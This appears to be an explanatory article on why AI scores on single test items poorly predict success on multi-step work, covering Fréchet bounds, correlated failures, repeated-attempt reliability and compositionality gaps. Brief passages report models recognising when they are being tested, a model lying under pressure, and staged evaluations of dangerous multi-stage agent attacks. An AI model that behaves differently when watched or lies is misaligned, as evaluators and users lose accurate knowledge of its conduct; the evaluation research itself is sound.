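# Testing an AI system on single questions and deploying it on their combinations

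## What does it mean to test the parts and deploy the combinations?

To evaluate an AI system, a tester gives it an input and grades the output by some rule. Many evaluations grade one answer or decision at a time. Companies then deploy the same systems on work in which many answers and decisions must all be right, such as paying a firm's bills or repairing a large program. Working out how well scores on single answers predict success at that work takes both probability theory and experiments.

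### Items, averages and tendencies

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers run each task several times, and each run is called a trial. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the result. A model may pass 90% of its trials on one task and 50% on another.

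A benchmark collects many such tasks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a standardized suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics fixed in advance, and attributes its value to its use as a proxy for real-world performance. The headline score is the average result, with each success counted as 1 and each failure as 0, so a system that gets 930 of 1,000 items right scores 93%. Another system can fail on 70 quite different items and also score 93%. Neither score shows whether the failed items ever turn up in the same piece of work.

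A test can measure what a system can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that dangerous capabilities determine which harms a system could cause, and propensities affect how likely it is to cause them. The EU's code of practice for AI models requires providers to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A model's propensities may not match its capabilities. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) points out that a model can correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences.

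Propensities are hard to measure because more of a propensity is not always better. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50% and $500 with probability 1%. A reckless system chooses wrongly, and so does one too timid to take any risk. For a capability, the standard statistical model makes the chance of success $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ the steepness and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so the chance of success is highest within an ideal band in the middle. The propensity levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

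Even this more careful method assumes that, for a system at a given level, failing one item makes failing another neither more nor less likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find $\theta$ by maximizing a sum with one term per item, and that sum is the correct likelihood only if the assumption holds. The assumption is standard in psychometrics and often harmless when the aim is to rank systems, but it matters much more when someone needs a system to get all the items right together.

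### An assistant that pays invoices

A company might use a language model as an office assistant, with access to its inbox, spending policy and payment system. This makes the model an agent, meaning that it uses tools over many steps instead of answering once. When an invoice arrives, the assistant must read it, apply the spending policy and send the payment. Under the policy, a manager must first approve any payment above $1,000.

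A tester can check each of these alone, by showing the assistant scanned invoices and having it state the amounts, giving it typed descriptions of purchases and having it choose between paying and holding, or giving it an amount and an account number and seeing whether it fills in the payment form correctly. Each of these is a part, meaning a single question, judgment or step that an evaluation scores on its own. A part's marginal score is its success rate without regard to the other parts. Joint behavior is how successes and failures on several parts occur together. The marginal scores set bounds on how often every part succeeds, but they do not determine joint behavior.

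Some of the assistant's tasks are conjunctions, which succeed only if every part is right. To pay an invoice, for example, it must read the amount, the currency and the account number correctly. If it gets the amount and currency right but misreads one digit of the account number, the money goes to the wrong person.

The approval rule makes one part of the work conditional on another. The assistant should hold a payment if the amount is above the limit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 invoices exceed it. An assistant that pays every invoice scores 98% on the decision to pay or hold, but it gets all 20 of the invoices for which the company wrote the rule wrong. Anthropic advises testers to include both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not, which helps as long as the tester knows which condition matters.

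The whole job is also a plan, in which each part starts from the result of the one before. If the assistant reads $1,200 as $120, the rule step can correctly apply the rule to the wrong figure, and the money goes out without approval. A later step may also catch the slip, for example if the payment system rejects an amount that does not match the purchase order. So whether one part succeeds does not determine whether the whole task does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a similar point about safety, that every step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, so tests should match the length of real use.

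An end-to-end test covers the whole task, so the system has to work with the results of its own earlier steps. Such a test would look much like a sample task in Anthropic's guide, in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and left the ticket resolved, all within ten turns. Testers can require every check to pass, or they can weight the checks and require a total above some threshold, in which case a run that skips the identity check may still pass.

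### How much testing stops at the single item

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited 16 benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Most were well-known tests of whether models are truthful, follow instructions or give answers that people prefer. Two trained coders from outside the author team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of real interaction, and agreed on 120 of 128 scores. One feature was whether success depends on keeping track of earlier turns in a conversation. Nine benchmarks got a 0, the score for single-turn tests, while three got a 1 and four got a 2.

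The unit of scoring mattered more than the source of the data. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million logged conversations between users and chatbots, and some of its items include five turns of history, but it grades a single response. Vishwarupe and colleagues count only four benchmarks as interactional, and these test different things. CURATe, for example, tests whether a model remembers a user's safety-critical personal facts over a long conversation. τ-bench, in which an agent with tools deals with simulated customers under a company policy, comes closest to the invoice assistant. It was the only one of the 16 benchmarks to get full marks for a realistic workflow.

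Nine out of 16 is not an estimate for the whole field, because the audit covers a hand-picked set of influential alignment benchmarks and leaves out the main tests of coding and web agents, which do grade whole tasks. Anthropic says that single-turn tests were the main method for earlier language models and that multi-turn tests are now increasingly common. Tests of propensity seem to have changed less. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) still measures with banks of separate items.

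Where researchers have scored both the parts of a task and the whole, AI systems tend to do worse on the whole than their scores on the parts suggest. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 agent benchmarks and concluded that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on the full task. On a leaderboard for calling software tools, the leading models chose the right function in a single turn quite dependably, but did much worse when they had to keep track of state over several turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. On TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of planning multi-day itineraries, GPT-4 met any one constraint far more often than it met all of them in the same plan, which it did 0.6% of the time. Later set-ups with stronger models and formal checking software reached about 65%.

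There are reasons to discount this a little. Albayaydh and colleagues chose papers largely for their analysis of errors, so a collection of failures is roughly what one would expect, and many of the figures describe models that are well out of date. They also report substantial progress on short web tasks and well-specified coding, and say part of the gap may come from how benchmarks define success, for instance by giving no credit for near misses. Asking for many things at once lowers a system's score even if it is no worse at any of them, so a low score on whole plans does not by itself show that combining is a separate difficulty.

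### Two other reasons a test can mislead

The inputs a system receives in use may differ from those in its tests. For example, the assistant may have been tested on clean scans of English invoices, while the company's suppliers send photographs of crumpled paper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such gaps between evaluation settings and the real world among the persistent obstacles to judging what AI systems can do. A system may also recognize when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release.

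Both problems are serious, but combinations pose a separate one that would remain if the company solved them. Suppose the company draws its test invoices at random from its own inbox, and the assistant cannot tell a test from a working day. The company then measures each part separately and finds that the assistant reads the amount correctly 95% of the time and applies the rule correctly 95% of the time. It still does not know whether the failures fall on the same invoices or on different ones. It also does not know how well the assistant applies the rule in the middle of a long session, using an amount it read itself instead of one a tester typed in.

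The second gap is partly a difference in inputs, since the rule step receives something inside the task that it never received in its test. But better sampling of the outside world does not close the gap, because the assistant's own earlier steps produce those inputs. A tester has to run those steps to find out what the inputs look like, and run them again whenever the assistant changes. Even if the company knew every individual rate exactly, it would still be uncertain which failures coincide.

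### Do failures depend on each other, and do the rates carry over?

Two assistants can each read 90 of 100 invoices correctly and apply the rule correctly to 90 of the same 100, yet differ in how many they handle correctly from start to finish. One fails at both parts on the same ten invoices, all in foreign currencies, so it handles 90 correctly. The other misreads ten invoices and misapplies the rule to ten different ones, so it handles 80 correctly. Their marginal scores are identical, but only for the first assistant does a failure on one part make a failure on the other more likely.

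Dependence can matter far more than this when the rates are low. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task, where success is the bad outcome. They consider a hidden cause that is present with probability $r$ and, when present, makes every attempt succeed. Tested alone from a fresh start, each of two stages succeeds with probability $r$. Multiplying these rates gives $r^2$ for the pair, but the agent actually completes both with probability $r$. If $r$ is 10%, the true chance is 10% and the multiplied estimate is 1%.

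Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues name a second condition, which they call the transport assumption. Their testers start the agent from a prepared state at each stage, as if somebody had already completed the earlier stages. To draw any conclusion about deployment, one must assume that the success rates from those prepared states are at least as high as the rates in any state the agent reaches by itself, whatever has happened so far. They say explicitly that the stage-by-stage test does not check this assumption. For useful work the assumption is reversed, and the company needs the assistant's success rate on the rule step to be at least as high within the task as in isolation.

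The strongest form of the transport assumption is that a part succeeds at exactly the same rate after every possible history. This would settle both questions, because the part's failures could not depend on earlier ones and the success rates would multiply. A more believable version is that the rate holds on average over the task, but this still allows failures to depend on earlier ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the hidden cause to show that a limit on the average is not enough for their guarantee.

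Transport can fail for ordinary reasons. The assistant may apply the spending rule correctly to a typed description but let a $1,200 invoice through when the supplier's email says the deadline is today. *Operational Alignment* argues that current evaluations do not show a deployer whether a model will keep a stated rule under this kind of pressure. It proposes matched pairs of cases that share the facts relevant to the rule but differ in one realistic circumstance. The rate could also go up inside the task, for example because the assistant can look up the policy there.

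Vishwarupe and colleagues have some direct evidence that surroundings affect how models answer, and that the effect differs between models. They put the same 15 questions to three models under four sets of standing instructions. Coders then rated the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had applied. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties alongside the answer. Claude Opus 4.7's rating for helping users check the answer rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2 under that set, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A tester therefore cannot measure the effect of a setting on one model and apply the same correction to another. However, the experiment varied the instructions and not the models' own earlier actions, which build up over a long task.

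## What do scores on the parts imply about the whole?

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant knows exactly how often the assistant gets each part of a payment right. It can use these marginal scores alone to calculate the highest and lowest possible success rates for whole payments, however the failures depend on one another. The range is narrow for two or three reliable parts, but it can run from never to almost always for a hundred parts.

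### The highest and lowest possible success rates

Let a task have $n$ parts, and let part $i$ succeed with probability $p_i$. The whole task succeeds only if every part does, so its probability of success is at most the smallest $p_i$.

For the lower limit, it is easier to count failures. The task fails if at least one part fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. (It may be less, because a task on which two parts fail counts twice in the sum.) This is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. Part $i$ fails with probability $1-p_i$, so the task succeeds with probability at least $1-\sum_i(1-p_i)$, which equals $\sum_i p_i-(n-1)$. Putting the two limits together gives the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935:

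$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all } n \text{ parts succeed})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If ten parts each succeed 99% of the time, each part fails ten times over 1,000 payments. If all ten parts fail on the same ten payments, the other 990 go through correctly. If no two parts fail on the same payment, the failures spoil 100 payments and 900 go through. So the success rate lies between 90% and 99%. With 100 such parts, there are 1,000 failures, enough to spoil every payment, so the range is 0% to 99%.

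If the failures are independent, the success rates multiply, and the result falls somewhere in between:

| Parts, each at 99% | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 13.4% | 99% |

For a few reliable parts, multiplying gives almost the worst case. With ten parts it overstates the true rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, but it can understate it by 8.6. The danger of optimism is greatest when a task contains about one failure on average, as with 100 parts at 99%. Even then, multiplying never overstates the rate by more than about 37 percentage points, for any number of parts and any success rates. (For a given total of failure rates the product is largest when the parts are equally reliable, and $(1-1/n)^n$ always stays below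 $1/e$, or 36.8%.)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which studies guarantees for agents built from several components, considers four components that each succeed 75% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 31.6%. Without that assumption, the Fréchet lower bound on that chance is zero, as it is whenever the average success rate of $n$ components is $1-1/n$ or less. The paper calls the figure from independence "wrong in the unsafe direction" and the lower bound "right and useless". It also proves that nobody can tighten either the upper or lower Fréchet bound without further information, because some pattern of failures reaches each of them.

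For two parts, the missing information is a single number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) relates the joint success rate to the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes, which is positive if they tend to succeed and fail together and negative if they tend not to:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each part succeeds half the time, the pair succeeds 0%, 25% or 50% of the time when the correlation $\rho$ between the parts is $-1$, 0 or 1. If each part succeeds 95% of the time, the pair's success rate can only range from 90% to 95%. It is lowest when the two parts never fail together, and $\rho$ is then about $-0.05$, its minimum. The paper therefore warns against multiplying an agent's confidence in its separate steps. Even if exactly 80% of the steps rated at 80% confidence succeed, and likewise at every other level, the product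 can overstate or understate the chance that the whole task succeeds.

The same bounds apply to failures, which matters when a company relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 2% chance that both fail, but the true figure may be anything from 0% to 10%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, uses this example and advises evaluators to use the bounds unless they have evidence that the failures are independent.

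### Accuracy when a rare condition holds

An overall score limits accuracy under a rare condition even more loosely. Let the condition arise with probability $c$, let $a$ be the overall accuracy, and let $x$ and $y$ be the accuracy with and without the condition. Then $a=cx+(1-c)y$. Since $y$ can be anything from 0 to 1, solving for $x$ gives

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-a}{c}\Big)\ \le\ x\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{a}{c}\Big)$$

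Suppose 1% of invoices exceed the approval limit and the assistant decides 99% of all invoices correctly. Among 1,000 invoices, ten are then above the limit and ten are decided wrongly. All ten errors could be on invoices above the limit, or none of them could, so the overall score doesn't narrow down the assistant's accuracy above the limit, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. To guarantee even 90% accuracy on those invoices, the company would need an overall score of at least 99.9%.

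Testing invoices above the limit separately would be much better. This approach works for any condition the tester has thought of, but conditions can also occur together. Suppose 1% of invoices exceed the limit and, independently, 1% come from a supplier that has just changed its bank account. Only one invoice in 10,000 has both features. An assistant could get every such invoice wrong and still score 99.99% overall and do well on separate tests of each feature.

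Having to recover from an error is another rare condition. Suppose the assistant misreads the amount on 5% of payments, and a final check gives the right verdict on 95% of payments. The check could still catch none of the misread amounts, because the 5% of payments it gets wrong could be the same 5% that the assistant misread.

### Two beliefs about one coin

A company that wants to know how often whole payments will succeed needs to predict several outcomes at once. Machine-learning researchers call this a joint prediction, and a prediction about one outcome a marginal prediction. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show how much the two can differ, using two predictors of the same coin. The first treats the tosses as independent, each with a 2/3 chance of heads. The second predicts that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that this is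 heads. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss. For ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives 1 in 3.

No score on single predictions can distinguish these two, however many tosses it covers. This can happen even when the tosses don't influence each other. Given the coin's bias, the tosses are independent, but while the bias is unknown, each toss is evidence about the rest. Anyone deploying an AI system is in a similar position if they know its average success rate but not its rate on the kind of work they will give it.

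The difference can change which choice is best. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, a service recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally likely types of user. One type almost always enjoys film A and almost never enjoys film B, and the other type is the reverse. The first type also has a 73% chance of enjoying film C and a 50% chance of enjoying film D, and these chances are again reversed for the other type. Judged one at a time, C and D look better, because a new user has a 62% chance of enjoying each of them and only a 50% chance of enjoying A or B. But A and B are the better pair, because almost everyone enjoys one of them, while about 13.5% of users of either type dislike both C and D. In the same way, two weak checks on an invoice may together catch more errors than two stronger ones, if the weak checks miss different errors.

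### Good single predictions, bad decisions

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a predictor can be perfect on each individual outcome and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

Their proof uses $\tau$ outcomes, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$. The outcomes are always all equal, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A decision-maker picks a sign $a_t$ for each outcome $y_t$ and receives

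$$r = 1-\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} a_t y_t\Big)^2$$

Since the outcomes are all equal, the best choice for even $\tau$ is half plus signs and half minus signs, which makes the sum zero and the reward always 1. Now suppose the decision-maker knows only that each outcome is 50:50, and multiplies these correct probabilities as if the outcomes were independent. By that calculation, every choice has the same expected reward, $1-1/\tau$. The decision-maker therefore has no reason to prefer any of them, picks one at random, and actually gets $1-1/\tau$ on average.

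With two outcomes, that means an average reward of 0.5 where 1 was available. With ten it is 0.9, so doing no better than random can still mean only a small loss. The theorem shows that such decision problems exist, but not how common they are. Good joint predictions, however, are enough for any decision about those outcomes. Let $d$ be the error of the joint prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Wen and colleagues prove that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2d}$. An error of 0.005, for example, reduces the expected reward by at most 0.1.

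*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven neural network methods on small, randomly generated classification problems. After tuning, the methods were almost equally good at predicting one label at a time, with accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6% and average error between 0.122 and 0.130. When they predicted ten labels jointly, the errors ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Two of the methods were identical except that one added a fixed random function to each of its networks to represent uncertainty before training. This addition left the error on single labels almost unchanged but cut the joint error by a quarter, from 1.356 to 1.015.

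The researchers then had most of the methods make decisions. In each problem, a method repeatedly chose among 1,000 options, learning about them from the rewards it received. Over 50,000 choices, methods with better joint predictions lost much less reward, while the quality of their single predictions had no significant correlation with the loss, perhaps partly because the single-prediction scores varied too little to explain much of it. The experiment also used small networks on artificial problems, which are very different from an office assistant and its work. Still, it shows that the gap occurs in ordinary trained systems and not only in examples built to produce it.

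### Why an agent can succeed 20 times in a row

Multiplying an agent's average score can also give a figure that is far too low. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses software tools. It passes only if the final database contains every required change and no others, and on some tasks its last message must also meet certain conditions. Each model attempted each task 20 times from the same starting state, although the simulated customer's wording could vary.

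Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts. If each attempt had that chance of success independently of the others, Opus 5 would pass all 20 attempts at a task with probability $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%, and would probably not do so on any of the 507 tasks. It actually passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks (47.5%).

This is because Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It never passed 106 of the tasks, and it succeeded about 60% of the time on the remaining 160. Each task has its own success rate, and the average score combines tasks that Opus 5 nearly always passed with tasks it never passed.

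The usual name for success in all of $k$ attempts is pass^k. Let $\theta$ be an agent's success rate on a randomly chosen task. If attempts at the same task are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k = E[\theta^k]\ \ge\ (E[\theta])^k$$

where $E$ is the average over tasks. For two attempts, the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of $\theta$ across tasks. So for repeated attempts at one task, multiplying the average can only be too pessimistic, and it is exact only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

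Two models with nearly the same average can therefore differ a great deal in how dependably they work:

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | At least one of 20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

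GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a percentage point of each other on a single attempt. But Astra tends to pass a task every time or not at all, while Kimi-K3 passes almost every task sometimes and few of them always. If the company can easily check results and start again from a clean state, Kimi-K3 will eventually get more tasks done. If the first attempt takes effect immediately, as when a refund goes straight to the customer, Astra is safer on the tasks it can do, provided somebody knows which tasks those are.

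The percentages for all 20 attempts are slightly too high for some models. Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 counts as 0.36 of a task. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate gives zero to any task with a single failure, and so hardly separates the weaker models. The counts of tasks passed on every attempt avoid this overestimate, and they show the same large gap between Astra and Kimi-K3.

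If a company drew 20 tasks independently at random from the benchmark, Opus 5's chance of getting them all right would be about 0.03%, not 47.5%, because each new task could be one the model cannot do. Multiplying success rates gives the wrong answer only when the pieces of work have something in common.

Real work often lies between those extremes. An assistant may handle many refunds that differ in their details but require the same skill. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore tests ten different instances of each type of task instead of repeating one instance ten times. The agent, which works through a command line on business software, got all ten instances right 69.4% of the time for ordering items from a catalog, 55.0% for creating forms, and 0% for every category that required reading or computing a displayed value. So an agent's failures can cluster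 by type of task as well as by individual task, and a company that gives it only catalog orders will see a very different success rate from one that gives it a mixture of tasks.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, shows similar clustering over three attempts. On the tasks labelled "B-divert", 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times. On those labelled "C-stop", GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on every task it solved at least once, so retrying would not have helped it there.

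### How consistent are agents from one run to the next?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) studied this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. If a model had a setting for randomness in its choice of words, they set it to zero.

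They found low consistency in every model's outcomes, with agents often failing tasks they had solved before. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, a combined score for consistency, predictability and tolerance of small changes, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton group's online summary, reports a substantial gap for every model between solving a task at least once and solving it every time.

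This is compatible with the long runs of success in Li and colleagues' data. Opus 5 succeeds 20 times in a row far more often than it would if its attempts were independent, but it still gives mixed results on 160 of 507 tasks. The Princeton tests also cover other tasks and mostly older models.

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes by averaging $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. They report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But a small model can also be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time, and the score alone does not separate this from dependable success.

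A faulty test can also make failures cluster on certain tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly will fail every time. A tester should check the tasks a model never passes before concluding that a weakness in the model explains the cluster.

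Clustered failures are less of a problem if someone can predict them, since the company can then send those tasks to a person. Asking the agents how confident they are only partly helps with this. In recent models, average confidence matches average success better than in older ones. The ability to tell the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong has generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

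### One bad part is enough to fail the whole

The Fréchet bounds make low scores on parts much more informative than high ones. If the assistant reads account numbers correctly only 60% of the time, and a payment needs the right number, at most 60% of payments can succeed. The company can establish this limit without testing the other parts or knowing how success on one part depends on success on another.

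A high score on one part does not guarantee a high score on the whole. Suppose the company wants at least 95% of tasks to succeed and each task has 100 parts. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts given earlier in the same text, shows that it is enough for the parts' failure rates to add up to no more than the failure rate the company will accept for the whole, here 5%. The parts must then score at least 99.95% on average. This is demanding, but some parts can score lower if others score higher, because the lower bound on the whole's success rate depends on the sum of the scores. The paper also cautions that a weak lower bound does not prove that joint performance is poor.

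A run can also fail even though everything a tester checks along the way looks fine. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had finished normally, used a tool that changes records, and received no error from its last tool call.

When success is the harmful outcome, the upper bound is the useful one. If an attack requires five stages and an agent manages one of them at most 1% of the time, it completes the attack at most 1% of the time, however good it is at the other four. Assuming independence would be dangerous here, because with the hidden cause described earlier, the true rate equals the Fréchet upper bound, which is ten times what multiplying gives. The 1% limit holds only if the agent can't find a way around the weak stage.

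### The rates must hold inside the task

All these bounds depend on the transport assumption, because the $p_i$ in the formula are the parts' success rates in the deployed task. Suppose ten parts score 99% in isolation but succeed only 95% of the time within a working session. The company would use the isolated scores to calculate a minimum success rate of 90% for the whole, when the true minimum is 50%.

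The upper limit can also be wrong. An assistant that reads 60% of account numbers correctly from blurred scans in testing may get 85% right at work, where it can look up the supplier's record. More than 60% of payments could then succeed, and the company would have rejected the assistant for a weakness that matters less in use. The same kind of improvement would make the 1% limit for the dangerous attack too low.

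A part's score may depend on how the tester happened to phrase the question. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded their task instructions without changing the meaning, many models did worse, although most coped well with simulated tool failures.

Multiplication does give the right answer if the company uses the right rates:

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

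Here $A_i$ means that part $i$ succeeds, and each factor is the success rate of a part given that all the earlier parts succeeded. The formula holds however the parts depend on each other. To measure the last factor for a ten-part payment, the tester needs runs in which the assistant itself got the first nine parts right.

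## Does a system that can do each step also manage to combine them?

Researchers have tested whether models can combine steps by giving them each step alone and then the combination. Models often fail the combination even when they can do each step. The size of the measured shortfall depends heavily on how strictly the researchers tested the individual steps, and the shortfall usually shrinks when a model writes out its reasoning.

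### Early experiments

Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and turn left" means two jumps and then a left turn. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, a network trained on the rest got 99.8% of the held-out commands right. They also trained networks on every command that did not contain "jump", plus the command "jump" by itself. The best of these networks got 1.2% of the held-out commands, such as "jump twice", right.

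The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. Commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the network had already practiced that action in many combinations. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard network had an error rate below 1% on the "jump" test after practicing on a long series of small puzzles, each with new word meanings. It still failed completely on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in its training.

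In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that require two lookups, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. When a model got both single facts right, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower for larger models. A system's composition gap is the share of cases in which it gets every part right alone but the combination wrong. Press and colleagues calculate this share out of the cases with every part right, while some later studies calculate it out of all cases.

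Small recent models still show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models on 20 two-step chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 single questions correctly for each step, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical error was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

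### Two easy steps in one question

For *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 260 questions that each combine a common-sense step with one arithmetic operation. In one of them, a garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. How many items go in? When the two steps are posed separately, the common-sense question is which items belong in the cabinet. The arithmetic question is how many items there are in total, with the drill, the cords and the leaf blower already identified.

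They tested 61 models on 180 of the questions and had each model write out its reasoning. On average, the 16 models they discuss in most detail solved both steps separately on 80% of questions and solved the combined question on 51%. They also had 45 people without special training answer the same questions by hand.

| | Common-sense step | Arithmetic step | Both steps, separately | Combined question |
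|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

If Llama 3.3 did each step as well inside the combined question as it does separately, it would get at least 90% of the combined questions right (the Fréchet lower bound), however its failures coincided. It gets 73.3%. The other three models also score well below their lower bounds, so dependence between failures can't explain the loss. Either the models do the steps less reliably inside the combined question, or the question requires something that neither step tests, such as noticing that only some of the numbers count. The people's combined score lies within their bounds.

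The 29-point difference between the averages also slightly understates the problem. In about three quarters of the failures, or roughly 37% of all questions, the model had solved both steps separately. The difference between the averages is smaller because models sometimes get the combined question right after failing one of its steps.

Alazraki and colleagues found almost no gap on two older tests that combine two steps of the same kind. On MultiArith, which chains two sums, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, which chains two facts, models got both facts right 53% of the time and the combination 52%. So having two steps is not enough to cause the loss. Length is not the main cause either, since adding the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense step lowered its score only moderately. A statistical measure of how familiar a text is to a model suggests that questions that mix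 different kinds of steps are rarer in training data than their parts.

They also looked for the neurons (individual units in the network) that contribute most to the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the neurons for the combined question overlapped with those for the arithmetic step, and only 3% with those for the common-sense step. They conclude that the model uses only the neurons it uses for arithmetic. But the combined question and the arithmetic step have the same answer, in this case 5, while the common-sense step's answer is a list of objects. Since the method traces neurons that support a given answer, some of this overlap would appear even in a model that combined the steps perfectly.

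### Making sure of the parts first

A model may get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a wrong final answer to a combined question as a failure to combine only if the model has passed two checks. The model must first get every fact right across several rewordings, then answer each sub-question correctly on its own. The first check removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed the second.

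The 390 questions concern the dates of historical events, and each involves 2 to 11 facts. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (a measure of network size) scored 88–90% on the single facts. On the easiest questions, which compare two events more than 50 years apart, Qwen3-8B made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. Qwen3 had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, while DeepHermes had learned to imitate written reasoning.

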